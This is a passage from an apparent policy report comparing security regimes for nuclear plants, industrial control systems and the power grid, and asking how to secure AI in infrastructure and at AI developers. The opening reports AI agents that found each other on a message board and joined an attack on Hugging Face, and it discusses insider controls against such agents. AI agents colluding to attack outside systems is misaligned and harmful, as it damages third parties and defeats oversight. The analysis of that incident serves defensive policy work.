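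Comparing a model to an employee works less well for controls that depend on motive. An employee who steals risks losing their career and going to prison, and that risk deters many people who would never be caught in the act. A model has no career, and no court can punish it, so any deterrent has to act on the company that runs it. Employers also look for warning signs such as debts or a grievance. The nearest equivalent in these incidents was an agent stuck on an impossible exercise. Of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face attack, 93% came from the set that no OpenAI model had solved.

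Testing a model before release is the equivalent of vetting a person, but Anthropic admits that its testing didn't warn it of misalignment this severe. On the other hand, a company can rerun a model's decision many times with the facts changed, which no investigator can do with a person. It can also record everything a model does without invading anybody's privacy.

A model is harder to contain than an employee because it can run as many agents at once. Requiring a second person's approval works partly because recruiting an accomplice is risky, but 1,200 agents found each other within days. Some refused to take part, but METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. Using a different model as the second approver, as Nadella's principles imply, would help only if the two models fail in different ways, and in this case Sol agents joined an attack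 that the research model had started.

An emergency brake that depends on a person also needs automatic limits, because agents can take many actions before that person responds. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. At that pace, agents could take almost 150 more actions in the half hour OpenAI gives its staff to check a severe alert.

The agents were insiders only at OpenAI, which had given them computers and a task. Hugging Face's defenders faced an ordinary intrusion by a skilled and unusually persistent outsider. Only OpenAI could install the insider controls that might have protected Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had no way to check whether those controls existed.

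## How critical infrastructure decides which attackers to plan for

No regulator had told Hugging Face what kind of attacker to prepare for. The American nuclear regulator gives plant owners a written description of the attacker their guards must defeat, and tests the guards with mock assaults. Other industries pick an attacker from a graded scale, or start from the damage they most need to prevent and assume that an attacker will get in. These methods differ most in how they treat attacks by foreign states, which few companies could stop alone.

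### The attacker that a nuclear plant must defeat

A design basis threat is the officially specified attacker that a nuclear facility must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had design basis threats in its rules since 1979. One covers sabotage that could release radiation, and the other covers theft of material that could be used in a weapon. Power reactors have to plan only for sabotage, since their spent fuel is too bulky, hot and radioactive to attract thieves.

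The current rule, NRC's *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers with military skills who are "willing to kill or be killed" and know which equipment to destroy. They may carry automatic weapons and explosives, arrive by land or water, and use vehicle bombs. An insider may help them by passing on information, disabling alarms or joining the fight. The attackers may come as one group, as several groups or as individuals at separate entrances, and a plant must be able to defeat them in every case. The rule also lists an internal threat and, since 2007, "a cyber attack".

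The public rule contains only those three words about cyberattacks, whereas it describes the armed attackers' training, weapons and transport. The NRC had already addressed computer attacks in security orders but kept those requirements out of the published regulations because they were sensitive, according to NRC's *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*.

Many details of the armed attack are secret too. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), which explains that year's revision, leaves the exact weapons to separate documents for people with clearance and a need to know. The size of the vehicle bombs and the number of attackers are also unpublished. Secrecy keeps attackers from learning what the guards can't handle, and the NRC can update the documents without a new rule. But secrecy also makes the specification hard to criticise. Some members of the public wanted plants to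 prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001. The NRC disagreed, partly because official reports described the hijackers as four teams, but it didn't publish the number it had chosen. Unlike most of the public, an industry group saw drafts of the secret documents.

The NRC also limits the specified attacker to the largest adversary against which it believes private guards "can reasonably be expected to defend". The law reserves the most powerful weapons for soldiers and police, so the NRC thought it unreasonable to specify an attacker that only soldiers or police could stop. Some critics suspected the real reason was cost. The NRC replied that it may not legally consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, and that it hadn't done so.

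The attacker that nuclear plants must plan for partly reflects what their defenders can do, so real attackers could become more dangerous without the requirement changing. For example, the NRC left defence against hijacked airliners to airports and airlines. It cited studies of several plants which found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radiation to affect public health. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, Lyman (2026), who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects that plants still don't have to defend themselves against drones.

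The NRC did require plants to prepare for the results of such an attack. Since 2002 they have had to plan how to keep the nuclear fuel cool after a fire or explosion destroys a large part of the site. Those plans are useful whether an airliner, a bomb or an accident causes the damage.

### Enemies of the United States

A separate rule concerns who the attacker is. NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), also called 10 CFR 50.13, does not require an applicant for a reactor licence to add features specifically to stop an attack by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC traces the rule to fears that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. The exemption is still in force, and the NRC repeated it in *Attacks and destructive acts*, part of its 2026 licensing rules for advanced reactors.

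This division of labour makes sense for bombers and missiles, which usually only a foreign military has and a power company could not shoot down. The NRC insists that the exemption and the design basis threat are different limits, because the latter depends on what attackers can do, not on who sent them. A few saboteurs with rifles could fall within the design basis threat even if a foreign government employed them. The overlap causes little trouble in practice, since the fences and guards that stop terrorists would also stop these saboteurs.

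Cyberattacks are harder to divide this way. A state agency can use the same methods as a criminal gang, and defenders may not learn for months which one they faced, if they ever do. So plant operators can't decide during an intrusion whether the intruder is the government's responsibility. A limit based on the attacker's abilities would be more practical, but the public rule doesn't specify what abilities a cyberattacker has.

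### Testing by mock assault

The NRC has staged mock assaults on nuclear plants, known as force-on-force exercises, since 1991. A team playing the attackers tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to cause a meltdown. Lyman compares the exercises to a sophisticated version of laser tag. They have exposed failures that could not have been found by reading the plants' security plans. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the guards at 27 of those plants had failed, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand.

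The NRC ended the programme that summer, under industry pressure according to Lyman, and revived it after staff protested and went to the press. After the 2001 attacks it tested each plant every three years instead of every eight, and in 2005 Congress wrote the exercises into law. About 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year. Plants may have improved more than those figures indicate, because the NRC also made the specified attacker stronger after 2001.

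In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to stop leading force-on-force exercises by 2028. Plant owners will run them while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The NRC will also stop labelling the results "effective" or "ineffective". Routine security inspections will fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, and cybersecurity inspections will take place every three years instead of every two. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) describes the changes as keeping the same goals with about half the resources.

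Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that owners know their plants best, which should make the scenarios more realistic. He also said both sides will learn more if nobody is trying to win. The NRC will still choose the target inside the plant and approve the scenario. Lyman answers that owners will have many opportunities to bias the exercise in their guards' favour.

Groom's point about realism is reasonable, but the NRC could consult the owners and still lead the exercise. Dropping the pass/fail labels is harder to defend, because the public could not have learned that 27 of 57 plants had failed if nobody had recorded whether each one passed.

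The change matters more because the NRC also wants to rely less on detailed requirements. In June, NRC (2026) proposed replacing many of them with performance standards, which it expects to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings. In the NRC's announcement, its chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that the existing rules reflect the threats and technologies of the past. He may be right, but performance standards need a reliable test of performance, and the NRC is weakening its main test at the same time. Lyman adds that the proposal would redefine sabotage so that a deliberate meltdown as severe as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 would not count.

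### IEC 62443 and its four levels

Factories, waterworks and power companies have no single specified attacker. Many use IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from an industry alliance, defines its four security levels by the attacker they should withstand:

| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
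|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC SL1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| IEC SL2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| IEC SL3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| IEC SL4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

IEC SL1 might cover an employee who connects the wrong laptop by mistake. The other levels are vaguer than RAND's classes, which include budgets and numbers of people, so two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a criminal gang has "moderate" or "extended" resources.

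Motivation is the least certain of the four attributes. A company can inspect its own equipment, but it can only guess how much someone wants to attack it. For example, the manager of a small water utility may believe that no foreign agency knows the utility exists.

The standard lets different parts of a site have different levels. Engineers divide the site into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the communication channels between zones. Suppose a waterworks has an office network, a control room and a separate system that stops the pumps if the chlorine level becomes dangerous. The company might choose IEC SL2 for the office and IEC SL3 for the other two, then strictly limit what can pass through the conduit from the office to the control room. An intruder who gets into the office network would still have to get through that conduit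 to reach the control room.

Each zone can also have different levels for different purposes. IEC, the standards body, describes a rating with seven numbers, such as (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), where the fourth is for confidentiality. A zone with this rating needs strong protection against false commands but little against somebody reading its data, which suits equipment whose readings are not secret.

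The standard distinguishes three types of security level that people often confuse. The target level is the protection the company wants, the capability level is the protection a product can provide when properly installed, and the achieved level is the protection the finished site has. A waterworks that buys products capable of IEC SL3 but leaves the default passwords in place hasn't achieved IEC SL3.

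Some of the requirements reflect conditions that office security staff seldom face. Industrial equipment may run for decades and lack support for modern protections, so a company can use other measures instead, such as a guarded connection in front of an old controller. Security measures also must not interfere with essential functions. A login screen that kept an operator from closing a valve in an emergency would break this rule.

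The main weakness is that the owner chooses both the risk assessment method and the target level, and then pays to meet that level. A regulator or customer can require a particular level, but the standard doesn't include an official attacker to plan for or anything like the NRC's mock assaults.

### Starting from the consequences

After years of fixing flaws in energy systems, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, concluded that nobody could fix them all. They developed a method that begins by identifying what must never happen. The laboratory's *Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering* starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined adversary who targets a network "can and will" get into it.

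*Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes four steps. A company picks the few functions that must not fail, then maps the systems and suppliers those functions depend on. Next it works out where an attacker would have to strike to cause the worst damage, and what the attacker would need to know. Finally it removes or interrupts the digital routes to that point. The best protection is often physical, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure gets too high and has no software for anyone to change.

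In one case, researchers examined how an attacker might cut off gas to power stations. They narrowed thousands of miles of pipeline down to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices that needed better protection. A company can then spend a limited budget on those stations and devices without having to guess who might attack.

Oberhaus was writing for the laboratory that developed the method and reports no independent test of it. The laboratory says the first trial, at Florida Power and Light, was a success. Any result also depends on the first step, because a company won't protect itself against a disastrous combination of failures that it overlooks.

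The North American grid rules also start from consequences, but they use fixed thresholds. NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the grid, requires companies to rate their computer systems as high, medium or low impact, and the rating determines how many security rules apply. The criteria are in NERC's *CIP-002-8*, which the federal energy regulator approved in March (FERC, 2026).

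The high ratings go to large control centres, such as one that balances at least 3,000 megawatts (MW) of generation. At a power plant of 1,500 MW or more, a system is medium impact only if generating units share it and it could disrupt at least 1,500 MW within 15 minutes. For many substations, NERC adds up points for each line, with 700 for a line of 200 to 299 kilovolts and 1,300 for one of 300 to 499. A substation with more than 3,000 points is rated medium if it connects to at least three others. One with only 230-kilovolt lines would need five of them to score enough points. Systems covered by the standard that meet none of the criteria are low impact.

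Clear thresholds are easy to audit and don't require anyone to estimate an attacker's skill. But they rest on the assumption that an attack hits one site at a time. Twenty wind farms of 100 MW each would probably all be rated low, although together they produce 2,000 MW. An intruder who reached all of them through the same maintenance company could shut down more generation than a medium-rated plant provides.

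In 2019, NERC warned that a coordinated attack on many low-impact sites could affect a whole interconnected grid, according to Utility Dive. Most of the grid's assets are classed as low-impact. A set of recommendations followed in 2022, and NERC submitted new rules in December 2024. FERC approved them in March 2026 in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). Low-impact sites will have to check the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit, and detect malicious traffic.

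Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that detecting an intruder does little good if nobody has to act. FERC declined to add deadlines, pointing out that companies already need a plan for responding to incidents. Seven years is a long wait for these protections, given FERC's estimate that they would cost each small company about $34,000.

### Five attacks and the assumptions that failed

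Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Most outside experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility. The software got into the plant's control network even though that network had no direct connection to the internet. The operators also trusted their instruments, which showed normal readings while machines were failing. Isolating a network still slows attackers down, but engineers now treat it as one layer of defense among several. NIST's advice to expect false information in the control room addresses the operators' misplaced trust in their instruments.

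In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by remotely taking control of systems at three distribution companies. Those systems accepted commands from anyone with a valid login, on the assumption that only staff would have one. Engineers restored the power within hours, largely by operating switches by hand at substations. Utilities and regulators have since focused more on remote access, and FERC's 2026 order extends that focus to low-impact sites. The same attack in North America might still hit equipment outside NERC's rules, which cover a local distribution company only if it owns certain systems that protect or restore the larger grid.

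The 2017 Triton attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant targeted its safety system, which works separately from the ordinary controls and shuts the plant down when, for instance, the pressure becomes dangerous. Designers of these systems had planned for random part failures, and many plants relied on these systems to prevent a disaster even if an attacker took over the ordinary controls. The intrusion came to light because the safety system shut the plant down, and nobody was hurt. In 2020 the US government sanctioned a Russian state research institute that it linked to the attack. The part of IEC 62443 on dividing a site into zones, published the same year, tells companies to separate safety equipment from other equipment.

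Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state, which denies involvement. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI announced that the group had broken into the office networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis.

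Many defenders had expected intruders to give themselves away by stealing something or demanding money. Volt Typhoon's victims also included small organisations with little worth stealing, where a low estimate of the attacker's motivation is most likely to be wrong. The agencies told operators to search for intruders already inside. Haddad cited the case to FERC as evidence that detection without a response lets intruders stay. FERC's new rules will make such intrusions easier to notice but set no deadline for removing the intruder.

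The most recent of these attacks took place in Poland on 29 December 2025, less than three months before FERC's order, and closely resembled the scenario the order describes. Attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, according to The Hacker News (2026). The farms kept generating electricity and the plant kept supplying heat. Under NERC's thresholds, most sites of that size would have had low ratings.

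In August, CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency team, disclosed that the attackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant in the same month as the first. The investigation took more than three months and found an attack route that nobody had observed before, involving a private APN, a closed mobile-data network that a company rents from a phone operator. Engineers tend to trust such a network because the public can't reach it, much as Iran's engineers trusted their isolated one. It is too early to say what the industry will change.

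CERT Polska attributed the December attacks to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence. There was still no agreed answer a month later, so a plant owner who had to know the attacker's identity before deciding who was responsible for the defence would have been unable to decide.

### How well the practice has withstood states

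Infrastructure operators have done badly at keeping states out. The public evidence fits the assessment, cited by RAND, that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American infrastructure. In their 2023 annual threat assessment, the US intelligence agencies judged that China was almost certainly able to disrupt services such as oil and gas pipelines and rail systems. Volt Typhoon's years of access suggest that China can penetrate American infrastructure, although the group didn't cause a disruption that would have proved China's ability to do that too.

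The record is more encouraging when measured by the amount of harm. The Ukrainian blackout of 2015 lasted hours, and nobody has publicly confirmed that a cyberattack caused a blackout in the United States. Operators deserve some of the credit, because they have spare capacity, manual controls and staff who deal with storms and breakdowns every year. But states may also have held back for fear of retaliation or to save their access for a war. Either the operators' preparation or the states' restraint could explain the limited harm in peacetime, so the record can't show how the grid would cope if a capable state attacked.

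Nuclear plants are better protected against physical attack than most industrial sites, and they are the only sites discussed here with a long series of realistic tests. Those tests used attackers that private guards could be expected to stop, so they provide good evidence of how well plants would withstand a small armed group, but almost none for a foreign military or an advanced cyberattack.

Most of the rules were not meant to stop a determined state by themselves. Under the nuclear exemption, that job falls to the government, and NERC's thresholds limit the damage from losing a site without specifying who might attack it. IEC SL4 comes closest to describing a state's hackers, but each company decides whether any of its zones need that level. Idaho's method assumes a highly capable intruder from the start, but relatively few operators have used it. By mid-2025 the laboratory had completed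 just over 35 full engagements with utilities and military sites, while NERC's security rules applied to 1,673 organisations in the United States alone.

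## Securing AI used inside critical infrastructure

Engineers built most industrial protections around equipment that does the same thing whenever it receives the same input. An AI model in a power company, a waterworks or a hospital may respond differently each time, and the operator often can't inspect it or control when the vendor changes it. Researchers and governments have published plenty of advice on this problem, but far less is public about the AI systems that operators run.

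### Documented uses

Engineers have used machine learning in infrastructure for many years, according to CISA. Some modern industrial controllers run small models that spot anomalies or balance loads. These models usually produce a number or a category, so engineers can compare the output with what later happened.

The software company Epic supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. At the alarm threshold they examined, it missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Epic later revised the model. There was no attacker, but the case shows that a product can spread widely before outsiders check how well it works.

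Operators use language models for tasks that are more clerical. In November 2024, the California utility PG&E announced that staff at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant would use a generative AI tool to search the plant's records. The tool doesn't control equipment, but neither did the grid operator's assistant in Thapa and colleagues' scenario.

Claims about wider adoption are harder to check. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid and keeping transport safe. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, states that AI agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure, but it illustrates the risks with invented scenarios. Sheh and Stanley explain in *Concept Note* (2026) that in April NIST was still asking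 operators for examples of current uses. Such uses may not be rare, though, since utilities have good reasons not to disclose what runs in their control rooms.

### The CSIRO survey

The August 2026 survey by Thapa and colleagues tries to explain how AI changes the risk to whole infrastructure systems, instead of listing attacks. They searched for work from January 2015 to January 2026, screened 250 sources and kept 226. They then sorted the sources under five dimensions of risk, and a source could count under several:

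| Dimension | What it covers | Sources | How research differs from practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders | 157 | Researchers measure AI's abilities in controlled tests, while defenders must wait for people to check and approve each step |
| Infiltration pathways | Ways in through data, models and suppliers | 65 | Researchers can often inspect the model and its data, while operators depend on what vendors reveal |
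| Cross-system propagation | Failures that spread between connected systems | 23 | Researchers usually test one bounded system, while real systems share models, data and services |
| Control authority | Whether people, AI or attackers determine the outcome | 40 | Researchers often treat human oversight as a design feature, while operators need the time and means to use it |
| Response capacity | Whether organisations can detect, contain and recover from failures | 35 | Researchers often assume expert staff and mature tools, which many operators still have to develop |

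The counts show what people have written about, not how often anything has gone wrong. More than two-thirds of the sources concern new capabilities, many of which attackers could use against a site that has no AI. Only about a tenth concern failures that spread between systems. Thapa and colleagues attribute this shortage to the difficulty of observing such failures, so we can infer little from it about how likely they are.

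Keeping 226 of 250 sources is unusual, because systematic reviews commonly start with thousands of search results and reject most of them. Much of the selection here probably happened before the count began. The researchers sorted the sources by judgement, using 50 questions they had written in advance. Another team might get different numbers, though probably not different enough to reverse a gap as wide as 157 to 23.

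### Why laboratory defences transfer badly

Thapa and colleagues call the mismatch between research and operations structural because it recurs in all five dimensions. Security researchers typically assume they can repeat experiments offline, obtain the data they need and limit what the attacker does. Infrastructure operators have to keep a service running on a mix of old and new equipment, some of which they can't see into.

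A research team developing software to recognise false sensor readings at a waterworks can train it on recorded data, try thousands of attacks and retrain it after each failure. The waterworks can seldom repeat any of this because it has only short periods when it can take equipment offline. Its older controllers may not store data in a standard format, and if a vendor supplied the model, the contract may forbid examining it closely. Some processes also need a response within half a second. For these, one source in the survey recommends fast, fixed rules, with a language model analysing only selected cases.

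A good accuracy score can also hide an unworkable number of false alarms. Let *r* be the share of checks in which something is really wrong, *d* the share of real faults that the software detects, and *f* the share of normal readings that set off an alarm. The share of alarms that are real is then

$$\frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

Suppose AI software checks a pump every minute, and a real fault occurs in one minute out of 10,000, or about once a week. If the software detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal readings, only about 1% of its alarms are real. Staff would get roughly 100 false alarms a week, and many of them would stop investigating alarms. If each alarm shut the pump down automatically, the repeated shutdowns would do more harm than most attackers. CISA therefore tells operators to compare a system's false alarms with how often real events occur.

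Thapa and colleagues propose judging a defence by the time from the start of an incident to its containment, including the time needed to confirm the alarm, interpret it, get approval and act. Cutting detection from ten seconds to one hardly matters if approval takes 20 minutes. They also want explanations that help an operator decide whether to trust a recommendation, and incident plans that cover the AI's prompts, data sources and permissions.

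The constraints are believable, but the evidence for them is mostly statements by practitioners and government agencies. Thapa and colleagues quote CISA's guidance on old equipment, strict timing and distracting alarms, so their survey isn't independent evidence on those points. They also don't measure how many defences have failed in use because of these constraints.

### What the agencies advise

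The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners on AI in operational technology is voluntary and has four principles.

The first is to understand AI. A model can become less accurate as a plant changes, because it learned from data about the old process. Staff may misread its output, or lose the skills they would need if it failed. CISA wants owners to agree with the vendor and the installer beforehand on who is responsible for what.

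Under the second principle, owners consider whether they need AI, and look first at established technology. In CISA's fictional example, a company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures. It decides in advance that the system should cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, with few false alarms. These written targets give it grounds to reject a product that merely looks impressive. The principle also covers data, since a plant might normally discard its pressure or voltage readings, but a model trained on them may retain some of that information for much longer. Vendors that discover their AI can give improper advice should tell their customers.

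The third principle concerns governance and testing. Companies should try the AI first on test systems, next on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the live plant. CISA concedes that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

The fourth is to build in oversight and a safe fallback. CISA states that "humans are responsible for functional safety", whatever tools they use. Companies should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, and set the point at which a process returns to a non-AI system. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Logs should record the AI's actions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell them apart from those of a person or an ordinary program.

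This is sensible advice, but it leaves the hardest decisions to the operator. CISA tells companies to set thresholds for abandoning the AI without explaining how to choose them. Thapa and colleagues call this a "principle-to-procedure gap". Some of this gap is unavoidable in a document that has to cover dams, railways and power plants. Human responsibility is also less clear than it sounds, because overlapping rules often don't specify who approves a model update or who may order the fallback. An operator can be responsible for a decision without having the right to examine the model that recommended it.

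The agencies' May 2026 guidance on AI agents is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should value resilience and reversibility above efficiency. They also say that people, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. This guidance is about office IT and refers readers to the 2025 document for operational technology.

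Some of its advice would be hard to apply in a plant. The agencies want an agent to stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. That is usually safe in an office, but stopping a chemical process halfway may be more dangerous than continuing. Some actions in a plant also can't be undone the way a deleted file can be restored. For example, a utility can't recall untreated water that has already reached people's homes.

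NIST plans more specific guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. It will cover predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation, old equipment and "graceful degradation", in which a system loses functions gradually instead of failing all at once. The note by Sheh and Stanley lists these topics but doesn't yet set requirements.

### Separated networks

Separation, such as the zones in IEC 62443, works as well for an AI system as for any other. CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI, using a one-way link if the data goes to the business network. This way, an intruder who takes over the AI has no path back into the control network.

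The AI's advice still has to reach the control room to be useful, and usually a person takes it there. A one-way link can't stop an engineer from reading a wrong switching sequence on an office screen and carrying it out. This matters more with language models than with older office software, because language models produce instructions that people can follow directly.

Staff can also get around the separation by pasting error messages or network diagrams into a public chatbot. Thapa and colleagues call such unapproved use "shadow AI" and recommend giving staff an approved alternative, which is more realistic than a ban because people use these tools to save time.

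Many sites lack proper network separation. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, describes attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Much of the affected equipment should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and wasn't separated from other parts of the network. These failures involved ordinary control equipment, but a utility with the same weaknesses can't rely on separation to contain an AI product.

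### Predictable components

Engineers can certify a conventional safety device by specifying what it must do for each kind of input and then testing it. A language model accepts almost any text, so nobody can list its inputs. Reducing the model's usual randomness makes its answers more repeatable, but small changes in wording can still alter them, and a vendor update may invalidate earlier tests.

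The software around the model can still be predictable. Thapa and colleagues suggest "runtime assurance envelopes", which set fixed limits on what an AI component may access, recommend or change. For example, a model might propose pump speeds, and a simple controller would reject any outside a tested range. Their survey lists these envelopes as a subject for future research, although industrial controllers have enforced simple limits for decades.

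Limits work best when engineers can write them as numbers. They are harder to write for switching advice, because each step may be safe by itself while the sequence is dangerous. Software that checked the sequence would need accurate, current data on the whole grid, which an attacker might also falsify.

### Manual override

An override is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time and still knows how to run the process without the AI. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It is well established that people tend to trust automated advice too much, and they did so long before language models existed. Thapa and colleagues argue that persuasive text makes this tendency worse, which is plausible but has less evidence.

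Manual operation is demanding even where AI plays no part. In a survey by the training organisation SANS, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) takes the figure from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, in which the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues for making resilience central to American AI policy. These are self-assessments, and some of the other organisations might be able to keep most services going. Even so, operators should try manual operation for longer than a day or two before writing "revert to manual" in a plan.

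Returning to older automation is usually easier, provided the company has kept it working. A power company that replaces its forecasting software with AI would have to keep maintaining the old program and training people to use it. That expense reduces the savings that justified the AI, so the fallback is likely to decay unless the company tests it regularly. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace human workers, which would also leave fewer people able to take over.

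### Shared vendors and cascading failures

Emergency plans often rely on neighbouring operators not failing at the same time. Suppose two power companies back each other up, and each has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that both companies fail on the same day is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If both use the same model and every failure comes from a bad update to it, that chance rises to one in 100. Each company's own risk is 1% in either case, so neither would find the higher joint risk by examining only its own systems.

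Ordinary software provides good evidence that this can happen. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals in many countries. Those crashes were obvious, whereas a bad update to an AI assistant might leave it running and giving plausible but wrong advice. Companies might then discover that they shared a problem only by telling each other what they had seen.

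The AI-specific cascading failures described in the literature are mostly hypothetical. In one scenario that Thapa and colleagues outline, an attacker corrupts a forecast of electricity demand, the grid schedules the wrong amount of generation, protective equipment disconnects, and the outage spreads. In another, AI systems that protect neighbouring parts of a grid react to each other and enlarge a disturbance they should have damped. Each step is possible, but Thapa and colleagues describe the evidence as sparse and cite no case in which the whole sequence occurred.

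As Pendleton and colleagues point out, AI also depends on critical infrastructure for electricity, water and telecommunications. A power company that relies on a remotely hosted AI tool to restore service after a blackout might therefore lose the tool in the same blackout. The data centre probably has backup generators, but the communication lines between it and the control room may not stay up as long.

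Buying from different vendors reduces the risk from a single bad update. It helps less against planted text, since some of the attacks in Gray Swan's contests worked on several models. It may not help at all if the vendors have built their products on the same underlying model. Operators may not be able to tell this from the product name, so they have to ask their vendors, and neighbouring companies would also have to share the answers with each other.

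## Whether AI developers should be secured like critical infrastructure

Two neighbouring power companies can ask their vendors whether their AI products run on the same model, but neither company can make the model's developer secure it properly. American regulators require large power companies to follow detailed security rules but let AI developers write most of their own. Several proposals would change that, often citing power grids or nuclear plants as examples to follow.

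### Who chooses the attacker

| | RAND SL1 to SL5 | IEC SL1 to SL4 | US design basis threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker assumed | Five classes, from an amateur to a state's top-priority operation | Four grades, from accidental misuse to a skilled, highly motivated attacker with extended resources | A trained, armed group that may have an insider's help, plus "a cyber attack" with no public details |
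| Asset | A model's weights | Industrial control equipment and the process it runs | The reactor, or material that could go into a weapon |
| Who sets the level | The developer | The site's owner, unless a customer or regulator demands a level | The NRC |
| Who checks it | Nobody has to | The owner, or an outside certifier if somebody asks for one | The NRC, through inspections and mock assaults, which plant owners will run by 2028 |
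| Who answers for an attack by a state | The developer, if it aims for SL4 or SL5 | The owner, if it chooses SL4 | The government, except where a state's agents fit the official attacker |

The IEC and RAND scales both grade attackers with numbered levels, but a site that meets IEC SL4 may fall far short of RAND SL4, which defines its attacker much more precisely.

Who decides which attackers to plan for matters more than how the threat model is worded. A nuclear operator can't leave insiders out of its plans, because the attacker the NRC requires it to plan for may have inside help. Anthropic left sophisticated insiders out of its own threat model, and no regulator had to approve that. The NRC also limits its attacker to what private guards can reasonably be expected to stop, but it applies the same limit to every plant, and the government is responsible for enemies of the United States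 who exceed that limit. No law assigns responsibility for the attackers that AI developers leave out of their threat models.

### Theft compared with a blackout

Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours of the 2015 attack on the country's grid. An AI developer can't undo the theft of its model weights, because the thief can make more copies and run them without safeguards for as long as they are useful. Spare capacity and practised repairs do much to protect a power grid but are little help after such a theft, so nearly all the effort has to go into preventing it.

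Stealing model weights is more like stealing nuclear material, for which the NRC has a separate design basis threat, than like causing a blackout. But a careful inventory will show that nuclear material is missing, whereas copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never learn that a copy exists.

AI developers and utilities also have different priorities. A waterworks has to keep running, so its engineers accept old equipment and long waits between updates. A developer that suspects a break-in can disconnect its research computers and lose only time and money, which makes strict isolation more practical for a laboratory than for a utility. The service that the developer sells is harder to isolate. If hospitals and utilities rely on a model, cutting every connection to stop a thief would also cut them off, and the developer would face the same conflict between secrecy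 and continuity that they do.

### What other regulated industries have learned

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health care, payment cards, cloud services and defence contractors. This RAND study also drew on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It identifies four elements that a set of rules needs if companies are to comply:

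- leadership and institutional capacity, meaning a body with the authority, money and expertise to run the scheme
- security requirements
- compliance verification, meaning checks that companies do what the rules require
- enforcement mechanisms, such as fines, loss of a licence or bad publicity

Most of the evidence comes from schemes in which one of these was weak. NERC's grid standards were voluntary until Congress gave NERC enforcement powers in 2005, and before then some companies did not fully follow them. The American health privacy law covers more than a million organisations, yet the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60, while complaints rose substantially.

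The rules for chemical sites set 18 goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and let each site decide how to meet them. This was sensible, because a university that stored dangerous chemicals in one building could lock that building instead of fencing the campus. But the government went more than a decade without revising its cybersecurity guidance for these sites. The legal authority for the rules expired in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce them.

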